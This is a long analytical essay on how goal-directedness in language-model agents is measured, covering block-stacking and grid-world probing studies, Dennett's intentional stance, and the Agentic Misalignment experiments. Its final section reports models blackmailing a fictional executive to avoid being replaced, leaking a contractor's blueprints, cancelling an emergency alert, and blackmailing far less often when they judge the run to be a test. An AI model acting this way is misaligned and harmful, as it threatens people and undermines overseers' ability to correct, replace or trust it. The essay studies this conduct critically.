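When a model fails at a task, an observer can't easily tell whether it was unable to succeed or had no tendency to try. MEG doesn't separate these cases, because it assigns 0 both to a model that can't distinguish the two actions and to one that can but chooses without regard to the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give this problem as one reason to study models' internals as well as their behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective, though they accept that correcting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory remove some of the difficulties.

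Under the correction, a model that can tell the actions apart when tested separately but still chooses at random during the task scores 0. If the model can't tell them apart, *R*<sub>able</sub> equals *R*<sub>random</sub>, the formula divides by zero, and the model gets no score. Giving no score is right in this case, because the model had no way to show a goal in the test.

But the correction assumes that a model able to do every step can also combine them, which may be a separate ability. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on problems with one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. On average, the models solved both steps about 80% of the time when given them separately, but solved the combined problem only 51% of the time. Models trained for reasoning had as large a gap as the others, while people without special expertise had almost none. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of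 failures in language-model agents, finds the same pattern in tool use and planning. It suggests that agents are poor at noticing and undoing early errors, so a single error can ruin a long task. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, such failures would count as a lack of goal-directedness.

One transcript from the block-building tests is hard to classify. The blocks were 8.86, 5.10 and 8.17 cm high, and the model correctly decided to leave the tallest alone and stack the other two. The program then made it pick up the wrong block. The model put that block down, picked up the tallest and stacked it on the second tallest, so the shorter of the two towers was 5.10 cm high instead of 8.86 cm. It had written out the right plan three commands earlier. The model may have lost track of the plan because its memory or attention was limited, or because the goal had little influence on what it did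 once something went wrong.

Everitt and colleagues offer some evidence against explanations based on ability. They report that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although on three of the tasks they needed a nudge in the prompt to consider more than their first idea. To check whether long conversations were to blame, they took Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length doesn't explain most of the shortfall. But this check doesn't rule out a problem with combining steps, because the researchers told the models which step came next.

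The repeated measurements are more convincing, because a model that measures a block several times in one task and only once in another is able to measure it several times. Adding an encouraging sentence improved the results without making the task easier, so at least part of the shortfall was not due to a lack of ability. Encouragement closed only part of the gap, though, and a lack of ability may or may not explain the rest.

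Trying harder is not always better, either, since a model that never stopped measuring would never build a tower. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies this idea to measuring propensities, or what a system tends to do. More ability always helps with a task, but each task has a suitable range for a tendency such as risk aversion, and a system outside that range does worse. Tendencies predicted differences in results between systems with similar abilities. The first version of the measure covered only four tendencies, none of them goal-directedness, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds more.

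### Assigned goals and a system's own goals

If a current model scored 1 on every task in the block tests, we would know that it made full use of its abilities when someone asked it to build towers. Would this show that it had a goal of its own?

Everitt and colleagues say they tested only the pursuit of goals given in the prompt. A model may have other aims from training, such as keeping its answers short and finishing promptly, which could explain why it stops measuring. A low score for building towers might then reflect strong pursuit of those other aims. In online discussion of similar tests, one critic objected that obedience to a prompted goal matters less than whether a model has hidden goals. The critic allowed that skill at pursuing goals in written reasoning might come before the ability to pursue them inside the network, in which case the tests could give some warning.

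Zhou and Ackerman looked more directly for goals that nobody had assigned. They asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another. The choices formed a consistent ranking, which predicted about 94% of further choices. They then told the model that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. If the ranking reflected the model's goals, the model should have worked harder for outcomes near the top.

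Work that models did for outcomes they ranked highly won 51.2% of comparisons against work they did for outcomes they ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate the models. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences affected their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

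The result is strong evidence, but only against one kind of hidden goal in one kind of task. The models wrote short pieces and could bring about the promised outcome only by writing well for a competition that they may not have treated as real. The experiment also didn't include the newest and largest models. It did find one effect that the assigned task doesn't explain. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work beat work done with no cause attached only about 40% of the time. The prompt asked for good work in both cases, so the difference probably came from post-training, which teaches models to avoid helping with harm. This looks more like a standing aim than the rankings do, but developers put it there on purpose.

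A model can also choose a goal when someone asks it to. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked their own goals in a learning exercise, and their choices differed from people's. But the researchers designed the exercise, and a model that chooses a goal during it may have none once it ends.

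Better evidence of a system's own goal would be behaviour that serves an end the prompt doesn't mention and that continues when the prompt changes. MEG's version for unknown goals, which tries many utility functions and reports the highest score, could in principle find such an end, but it can't always distinguish an end from a means. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as high for controlling tomorrow as for controlling next week. Bostrom's instrumental goals are means of this kind. For example, a high score for keeping access to a server wouldn't show whether the system valued the access for its own sake or needed it for an assigned task. To find out, a researcher would have to give the system another way to finish the task and see whether it still kept its access.

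### Four questions about the blocks

Everitt and colleagues wrote the goal of each block task in the prompt. Post-training may have added a competing aim of finishing quickly. In the two-action example, the goal came from the person's rejections, and the model needed no goal of its own.

In the block tests, the model did most of the search in its written reasoning, where it listed arrangements and compared their heights, much as a classical planner would. The program carried out the model's commands and disturbed some of them, but it didn't choose among outputs. The tests are therefore unusually informative about the model, but much less so about products in which a scaffold or a person makes that choice.

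Within a run, the goal stayed in the conversation, and the model had to return to it after each disturbance. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash called the encyclopedia passage irrelevant and went on building. In another, it praised the passage as a great explanation and declared its task complete. Many of these runs lasted only about a dozen steps, so an agent could score 1 on every block task and still drift over a week of work. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies this slower problem of goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time.

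Swapping one model for another changed the scores while the blocks and instructions stayed the same, so the differences must come from the models. Nobody has yet tested the same model with different scaffolds (the programs around the model). If a scaffold instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to measure every block five times, the towers would probably improve. The subtasks would then have to use the same scaffold, or the formula could count persistence that came from the scaffold as the model's own.

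## The grid-world study and the dispute over objective measurement

When a model in the block tests built a poor tower, its behaviour alone couldn't show whether it had lost track of the plan or stopped pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate such cases by examining how the network represented its surroundings. An agent that walks steadily to the wrong spot may still be pursuing its goal if it represents the goal as being there. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness.

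### A small model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The prompt showed a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal. The model chose one move at a time and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids had 7 to 15 cells on each side and ranged from fully open to maze-like. The model tried ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and it tried each grid ten times.

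The researchers computed the shortest routes and counted a move as optimal if it lay on one of them. On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were optimal, and on the largest, 79%. The model made no mistakes in open grids, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in full mazes.

They then changed the grids in ways that kept the difficulty constant: reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them (swapping rows and columns), and exchanging the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model was evidently not relying on a habit such as going right whenever possible.

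However, a much cruder rule than planning would probably pass the same test. If an agent always stepped to the free neighbouring cell nearest the goal, its route would rotate with the grid. It would also perform perfectly in open grids and worse among walls, as the model did. Arghal and colleagues compared the model with the optimal policy but not with a rule like this, so their behavioural results don't show how much the model was planning.

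Three more grids contained keys. In one, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. Another had no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The last had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

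Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from games in its training data that keys mean progress. The association could also come from the prompt, which explains how keys work, including that the agent must pick one up before it can open a door. Removing that explanation from the prompt for grids without doors would help show which source was responsible.

### What the probes recovered

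Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. Arghal and colleagues took activations *h* from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and added the coordinates (*x*, *y*) of one cell. They trained the probe to predict whether that cell was a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. For a new grid, they took the most probable type *c* for each cell:

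$$\hat{c}(x,y) = \arg\max_{c}\ P(c \mid h, x, y)$$

Together, these predictions form a decoded map, which was right for 75.7% of cells on 11 × 11 grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was right for 39.1%, so the network doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form. The map was also blurred, in that the first probe usually labelled the true goal cell correctly but labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its best single guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two cells off on average, even on the largest grids.

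The researchers took a second reading after the model had finished reasoning, just before it gave its move. They also trained probes to predict the distance to the goal and the next ten moves:

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each cell | 75% right | 60% right |
| Distance to the goal | 3.2 steps off on average | 2.7 steps off on average |
| Next move | 41.5% right | 66.5% right |
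| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% of the time | Less often |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network from a broad picture of the grid towards the choice of the next step. The figures fit this, but the longer plans are less impressive than they look. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but a probe that knew only that the goal was below and to the right would do so about 3% of the time if the route mixed the two directions at random.

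The next-move result also shows that a probe can miss information. Arghal and colleagues point out that the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, yet the probe still got a third of the moves wrong. The move may have been stored at other points in the text, or in a form the probe couldn't detect.

### Whether the model uses the map

Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the goal's position, not that the rest of the network can use it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gives the example of a man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read. He possesses the information in a sense, but it can't guide what he does. A probe is like a translator hired by the researchers, who can tell them what the encyclopedia says without making the man able to read it.

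Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model acts on its map by comparing its moves with the decoded version. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

This is hard to interpret without a control. In an open grid, one or two of the four possible moves lead towards any given cell, so many mistaken moves would also count as correct on a map with the goal in a random place. Checking the moves against maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how many. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, at about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single goal cell. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions,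 the decoded maps did better than the true grid. But the more positions a researcher allows, the more moves count as correct, which is the bottle-cap problem again with a flexible choice of beliefs instead of goals.

They also intervened directly, using activation patching. They ran the model on two grids that had the goal or the agent in different places and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whereas copying all the layers always did. When both grids required the same move, copying left it unchanged in all 144 cases, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

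Copying the activations from every layer for the text that describes the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying them at the last word before the answer is nearly the same as copying the answer. Neither shows that the model uses the map the probe decoded.

Researchers could settle this with a narrower intervention, changing the activations during a run so that only the goal on the decoded map moves, say from the top left to the top right. The change would probably have to span several layers. If the model then headed for the top right, it would be using the map. If it kept going to the top left, the map would be a by-product, or at least not what guides the move. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, whose representation of the board did affect its output. For their own model,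 Arghal and colleagues leave the causal link as an open problem.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Attempts to measure goals draw on Dennett's account of how we attribute them. He distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an observer traces the electrical signals. From the design stance, the observer reads the program and assumes it will run as written. From the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the computer has the goal of winning and certain information about the board, works out the best move and expects the computer to make it. An opponent facing a strong program can usually use only the intentional stance. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour we can predict from this stance an intentional system, whatever it is made of.

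One objection is that the strategy works too easily, since we could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that Dennett therefore counts as believers only systems that we *need* the stance to predict, which excludes the lectern because physics is enough to predict it. But this seems to make having beliefs depend on who is doing the predicting. Martians who could calculate the future of humanity from physics would never need to think of people as believers. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett replies that these Martians would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour.

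He therefore considers himself a kind of realist. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that belief is objective, although we can detect it only by trying the strategy and seeing how well it predicts. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if the data can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list them one by one, even if nobody has found that description. For example, listing 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits, but if the dots mostly form regular bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. In *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, the philosopher Pascal Engel (1995) replies that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind.

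### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard draw a more sceptical conclusion from the intentional stance. If attributing a goal is a way of predicting a system, then a score for goal-directedness measures how well a chosen model fits that system, not a property the system has independently of the model.

Behavioural measures, including MEG and the method of Everitt and colleagues, require a researcher to specify the goal. But a mouse heading for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Each description gives a different utility function and may change the score. The researcher also has to simplify the mouse's surroundings, and can model them with fixed probabilities if there is only one mouse. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

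They argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is seeking cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese. The grid-world probes depend on similar choices, because Arghal and colleagues decided in advance which types of cell a probe could report.

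Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because someone could probably tell the networks apart by running each on a few examples, in which case the weights do contain the answer in a form the classifier couldn't use. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor substitute for pursuing a goal.

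They still accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations. They also concede that simulations could become outdated as people find new uses for agents.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned the observer's choice into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device follows a rule that takes inputs directly to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If the two are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system with a record of moves *y* is an agent:

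$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{agent})}{P(y \mid \text{agent}) + P(y \mid \text{device})}$$

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. In their tests, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent seeks one of the balloons. Each possible device reacts only to what is directly ahead and to its own last move. The table gives −ln *P*(*y*) for each description, so the lower number marks the better one:

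| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 makes an agent roughly 940 times more probable than a device. The method allows only these two descriptions, so it gives a device 92% probability for the random path, even though neither description predicts that path well.

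An agent in this sense doesn't need to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network played well even without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas the description "it wants to win" is short. Their test therefore bears on the version of the classical agent defined by its choices, and gives little evidence about whether a system plans internally.

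The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If devices include every possible computer program, some of them contain a planner and a goal. The agent description's advantage over the device description is then at most the length of the planner's code, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this effect by penalising slow programs.

One of Orseau and colleagues' examples seems to support Rajcic and Søgaard. The triangle heads for the magenta balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device description scores 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, and lower is better, so the triangle looks like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allow agents that sometimes change their goal, the agent description's score improves to 30.3. The triangle is now almost certainly an agent, although its path is the same. Orseau and colleagues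 themselves call the resulting probability subjective.

### Does dependence on a description make the result arbitrary?

The same example shows why the result isn't arbitrary. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A description therefore scores well if it predicts each move from the earlier ones. The description of an agent that can change its goal did this far better than either alternative. Observers decide which descriptions to compare, but once they have agreed on them, they can't choose which one predicts best.

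A harder test would put the triangle in a new situation, for example by moving the magenta balloon, as Kenton and colleagues moved the mouse's cheese. An observer who thinks the triangle seeks the balloon would then expect it to take a new path, while one who thinks it follows a fixed list of turns would expect the old path.

Experiments can also answer some questions about exactly what the goal is. The grid with two equally short routes can distinguish "reach the goal" from "reach the goal and collect a key when this adds no steps". The model took the route with the key 67% of the time, which supports the second, provided that it doesn't prefer that route when there is no key. No experiment can distinguish two goals that would lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, but such goals also give the same predictions.

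Goal-directedness scores depend on the choice of goal and environment, and no rule converts scores between those choices. A car's speed also depends on a choice, the frame of reference, without being arbitrary, but physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames. A score of 0.8 for building towers need not mean the same thing as 0.8 for crossing mazes. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that these scores don't measure a single quantity that a system carries from one task to another. This doesn't make all attributions of goals equally good, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept only those that predict successfully.

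Untested situations pose a harder problem. In online discussion, some alignment researchers have argued that the intentional stance can't support arguments about AI risk, which often concern circumstances unlike any seen so far. Others reply that we can require a description to hold in new circumstances too, but concede that finding one would probably require assumptions about how the system works inside. Probes could help. If the narrower intervention showed that GPT-OSS-20B uses an internal map to choose its moves, we would have a reason, beyond its record on familiar grids, to expect sensible moves on unfamiliar ones.

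### Four questions about the grid and its observers

The goal of reaching the marked square came from the prompt, but the attraction to useless keys came from training, the prompt's explanation of keys, or both.

The model did most of its visible searching in written reasoning, and the program around it only carried out the moves. Some of the search may have happened inside the network before the model wrote any reasoning, since a probe could already predict the next move 41.5% of the time. A rough representation of the goal's direction might also explain that figure.

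The prompt stated the goal and showed the current grid at every move, so the model didn't have to remember either. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, even though it had a record of its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models explore far better.

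Replacing one layer's activations had no effect, but replacing every layer's activations changed the move. Nobody has yet replaced only the goal's position on the decoded map. In the balloon tests, replacing the observer's list of possible agents reclassified a device as an agent, even though its moves stayed the same. Anyone who claims a system is an agent should therefore say which rival descriptions they tried and in which new situations those descriptions made worse predictions.

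## The blackmail experiments and the assistant character

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that models from several companies had blackmailed a fictional executive to stop him from replacing them. This is the best-known case of language models apparently protecting themselves, and it has at least three competing explanations. The models may have been defending a goal, continuing a familiar kind of story, or acting as a character that training had shaped. These explanations predict different results when experimenters change the prompt or the training, and researchers have now made several of these changes.

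### An email agent and its replacement

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads all the email at a company called Summit Bridge and can send messages without approval. The system prompt gives Alex a goal, such as serving American interests. From the emails, Alex learns that the company now prefers a global outlook and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex that afternoon and install a system with the opposite goal. Alex also learns from the emails that Kyle is having an affair.

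Anthropic first ran a version of the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.6 controlling a desktop computer. The model listed five options, including accepting the wipe and asking to talk with Kyle, then sent Kyle a veiled threat. To test 16 models, the researchers supplied the emails as plain text, told each model to think through its next steps, and took 100 samples per condition.

The experiments varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. One version removed the conflict by leaving the goal out of the prompt and describing the replacement system as a better performer with the same priorities. A second scenario tested the conflict without the threat. It guaranteed that Alex would not be replaced, but gave Alex the chance to leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival firm that claimed to share Alex's goal.

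| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Average of all 16 | 62% | 33% | 60% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the documents once in 100 samples.

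These rates describe models from 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, and that a zero score doesn't rule out harmful acts in situations Anthropic's tests don't cover. Training data from after June 2025 may also include descriptions of the experiment.

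### Runs that the model called real

Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and asked it to decide which before acting. Over 500 samples, the results were:

| What the model wrote | Share of samples | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

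Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a scenario is real, and that artificial tests may therefore underestimate misbehaviour. The added notice also greatly reduced blackmail. Even if every undecided run had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would have been only about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. The rate in the "real" runs was well below the rate without the notice too.

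The split also does not prove that the model's opinion about whether the situation was real caused its conduct. Some other factor could have made the model more likely both to blackmail and to call the situation real. Anthropic warns that the model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the action.

### Three explanations

The goal-pursuit explanation is the classical one. Alex has a goal, the wipe would end its work on that goal, and blackmail is the only way to prevent the wipe. Many transcripts fit this explanation. GPT-4.5, for example, called using Kyle's affair the "best strategic move". The Institute for Law & AI argues that such behaviour is best understood by looking at the threat and the incentives it creates for a goal-seeker, but doesn't claim that the models have true intentions. The goal could be the one in the prompt, or the model could value its own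 survival.

The story explanation starts from the base model, which learned only to continue text. In 2022, alignment researchers online began calling such a network a simulator, to distinguish it from the characters it produces. A simulator can write a character with any goal, and will write the character's failure if that is the more likely ending, so the network need not have its characters' goals.

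Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start. If a user asks a model to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. In the same way, they argue, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far rather than committing to one in advance. An AI that attacks people to save itself is a stock figure of science fiction, so a prompt about a threatened AI may well lead the model to play that character. Shanahan and colleagues were describing base models and thought it unclear how far the account would hold after post-training.

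*The persona explanation* gives post-training a larger role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Goals and values belong to this character, which carries them from one conversation to the next.

Marks and colleagues' evidence includes the finding that a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing a wish to harm people, although the training examples mention no such wish. They explain that someone who secretly plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions.

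The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations:

| Change | Goal pursuit | Story | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the goal line | Blackmail stops, unless the model values its own survival | Blackmail continues if the scene still suggests it | The result depends on the character's own values |
| Rename the character | No effect | The result depends on what the name suggests | Worse conduct if the new name weakens the link to the trained character |
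| Make the stakes mundane | No effect if blackmail still serves the goal | Much less blackmail | Little effect, since the character is the same |
| Change the post-training | An effect if training alters the goal or the acceptable means | An effect if training alters how the model expects AI characters to behave | A large effect, even from examples unrelated to blackmail |

### Deleting the goal

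Removing the assigned goal and the conflict lowered the average blackmail rate from 62% to 33%. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing entirely, as we would expect if the prompt had supplied its only reason to do so. Claude Opus 4's rate barely changed. It can't have been protecting an assigned goal, because it had none, and a replacement with the same priorities would have served the company at least as well.

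The models gave various reasons for blackmail in this condition. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. Others distrusted the claim that the new system had the same priorities, wrote that "self-preservation is critical", or cited ethical rules that didn't exist. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes. The variety resembles the changing answers in twenty questions, as if the models were composing motives to fit the scene. But some of it came from comparing different models, so a fairer test would regenerate one model's explanation many times from the same point in a run.

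The prompt may also have implied that the agent had goals worth protecting, even without specifying any. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line of the system prompt, which mentioned the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals.

The leak rate also depended on the goal. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals in the blueprint scenario. It leaked the documents in 84% of samples when told to promote individual autonomy, 57% when told to serve American interests, and 2% when told to put ethical principles first. This is consistent with all three explanations. An ethical goal gives a planner a reason not to leak, and it also suggests a more scrupulous character.

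### Changing the name and the stakes

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the name given to Claude Sonnet 4 affected its behaviour in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than when the prompt called it Claude. A goal stored in the weights should not depend on the name, so this result favours the persona explanation. The story explanation can also account for the result if the name Claude suggests a well-behaved assistant.

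The researchers didn't test the effect of the model's name in the blackmail scenario, where it was called Alex. The 2025 blackmail rates for Claude models may therefore be higher than they would have been under the name Claude. Sonnet 4 still misbehaved often in the sabotage test when it was called Claude.

The evidence on stakes is weaker. The control condition made the scene less dramatic but also removed every motive for blackmail, so it can't separate the explanations. Anthropic also tested a version with higher stakes, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and Alex can cancel the alert that would bring help. Of the ten models in this comparison, seven cancelled the alert less often than they had blackmailed Kyle, and three cancelled it more often. Claude Opus 4 went from 96% to 65% and GPT-4.5 from 67% to 7%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 79% to 94%.

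Most of the models behaved better when the scene was deadlier, which would not be expected if they were only following the drama. This improvement fits a character, or a planner, with some limits on what it will do. But Anthropic calls this version extremely contrived, and some models may have been less likely to treat it as real.

A mundane version of the scenario would keep the deadline and the leverage but change the plot. Alex might book meeting rooms, and Kyle's secret might be a taxi fare he wrongly claimed as an expense. The experimenters would need to make the threat just as likely to work, since a planner would also drop blackmail that had no chance of success. If the blackmail rate stayed the same, the story explanation would be much less convincing.

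### Changing the training

Kutasov and colleagues consider three possible causes of the blackmail in Claude 4 models: safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills produced it as a side effect, or safety training didn't adequately cover agentic situations. They favour the third. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of chat without tools, so in their view the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI when it was placed in an unfamiliar agentic setting.

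Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) emphasises the stories, but the gap in later training is just as important to this account, because the stories affect behaviour only where that training hasn't taught the model something else.

To test ways of closing the gap, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of example. They then measured its average misbehaviour in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

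| Added training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the set of dilemmas, which had about 28 times as much text, even though the AI in the advice data only talks to a user and never has to act. Training the model to copy good behaviour in similar scenes had helped much less. The persona explanation predicts this difference, because thoughtful advice reveals what sort of character is giving it.

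In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This result supports both the story and the persona explanations, and is harder to reconcile with a strong, fixed desire to survive.

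Goal pursuit could still explain the blackmail, because the training may have changed the methods the model would use without changing its goal. In a sample of reasoning after the advice training, the model still considers blackmail and mentions serving American interests, but it concludes that the company is entitled to replace it.

The evidence that other training has no harmful side effect is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But the tasks in that training were meant to make the model harmless, so the result can't show what happens when training rewards a model for finishing difficult jobs by any means that work.

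Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give a reason for caution about the persona explanation. They made three versions of a five-rule constitution, each with different reasons for the rules, and trained a copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the grid-world study, to follow each version. On the agentic misalignment test, two of the trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

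Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Character training slowed the shift toward harmful answers, but after 120 steps the character-trained models gave them about as often as the original model did after the same training. In 92% of these harmful answers, the model's reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". Such arguments appeared in only 34% of the original model's harmful answers.

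The models' excuses still reflected the character, but the reward had changed what the models did. Someone who knew only the character's rules would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The experiment used a small model and a different training method, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results for Claude. But it does show that teaching an agent a character doesn't always determine how the agent acts.

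### Whether the character is the whole agent

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a language-model agent's goal-directed behaviour. One extreme possibility is that the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The opposite extreme is that the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals.

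Between these extremes, a network might learn a simple rule for switching characters. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies about the Games, or it could play Alice, who knows about recent events, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would mislead the user even though neither character lies, and studying the characters one at a time would not reveal this.

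One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task about dice and a request for help poisoning a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote the result that led to the dice task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many such messages, its base model usually favoured neither result. Perhaps the network itself has acquired preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles the matter.

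Good behaviour can't show which character post-training has selected. In online discussion, one critic pointed out that a story about a kind person and a story about a villain pretending to be kind can be identical until the villain's plan comes out.

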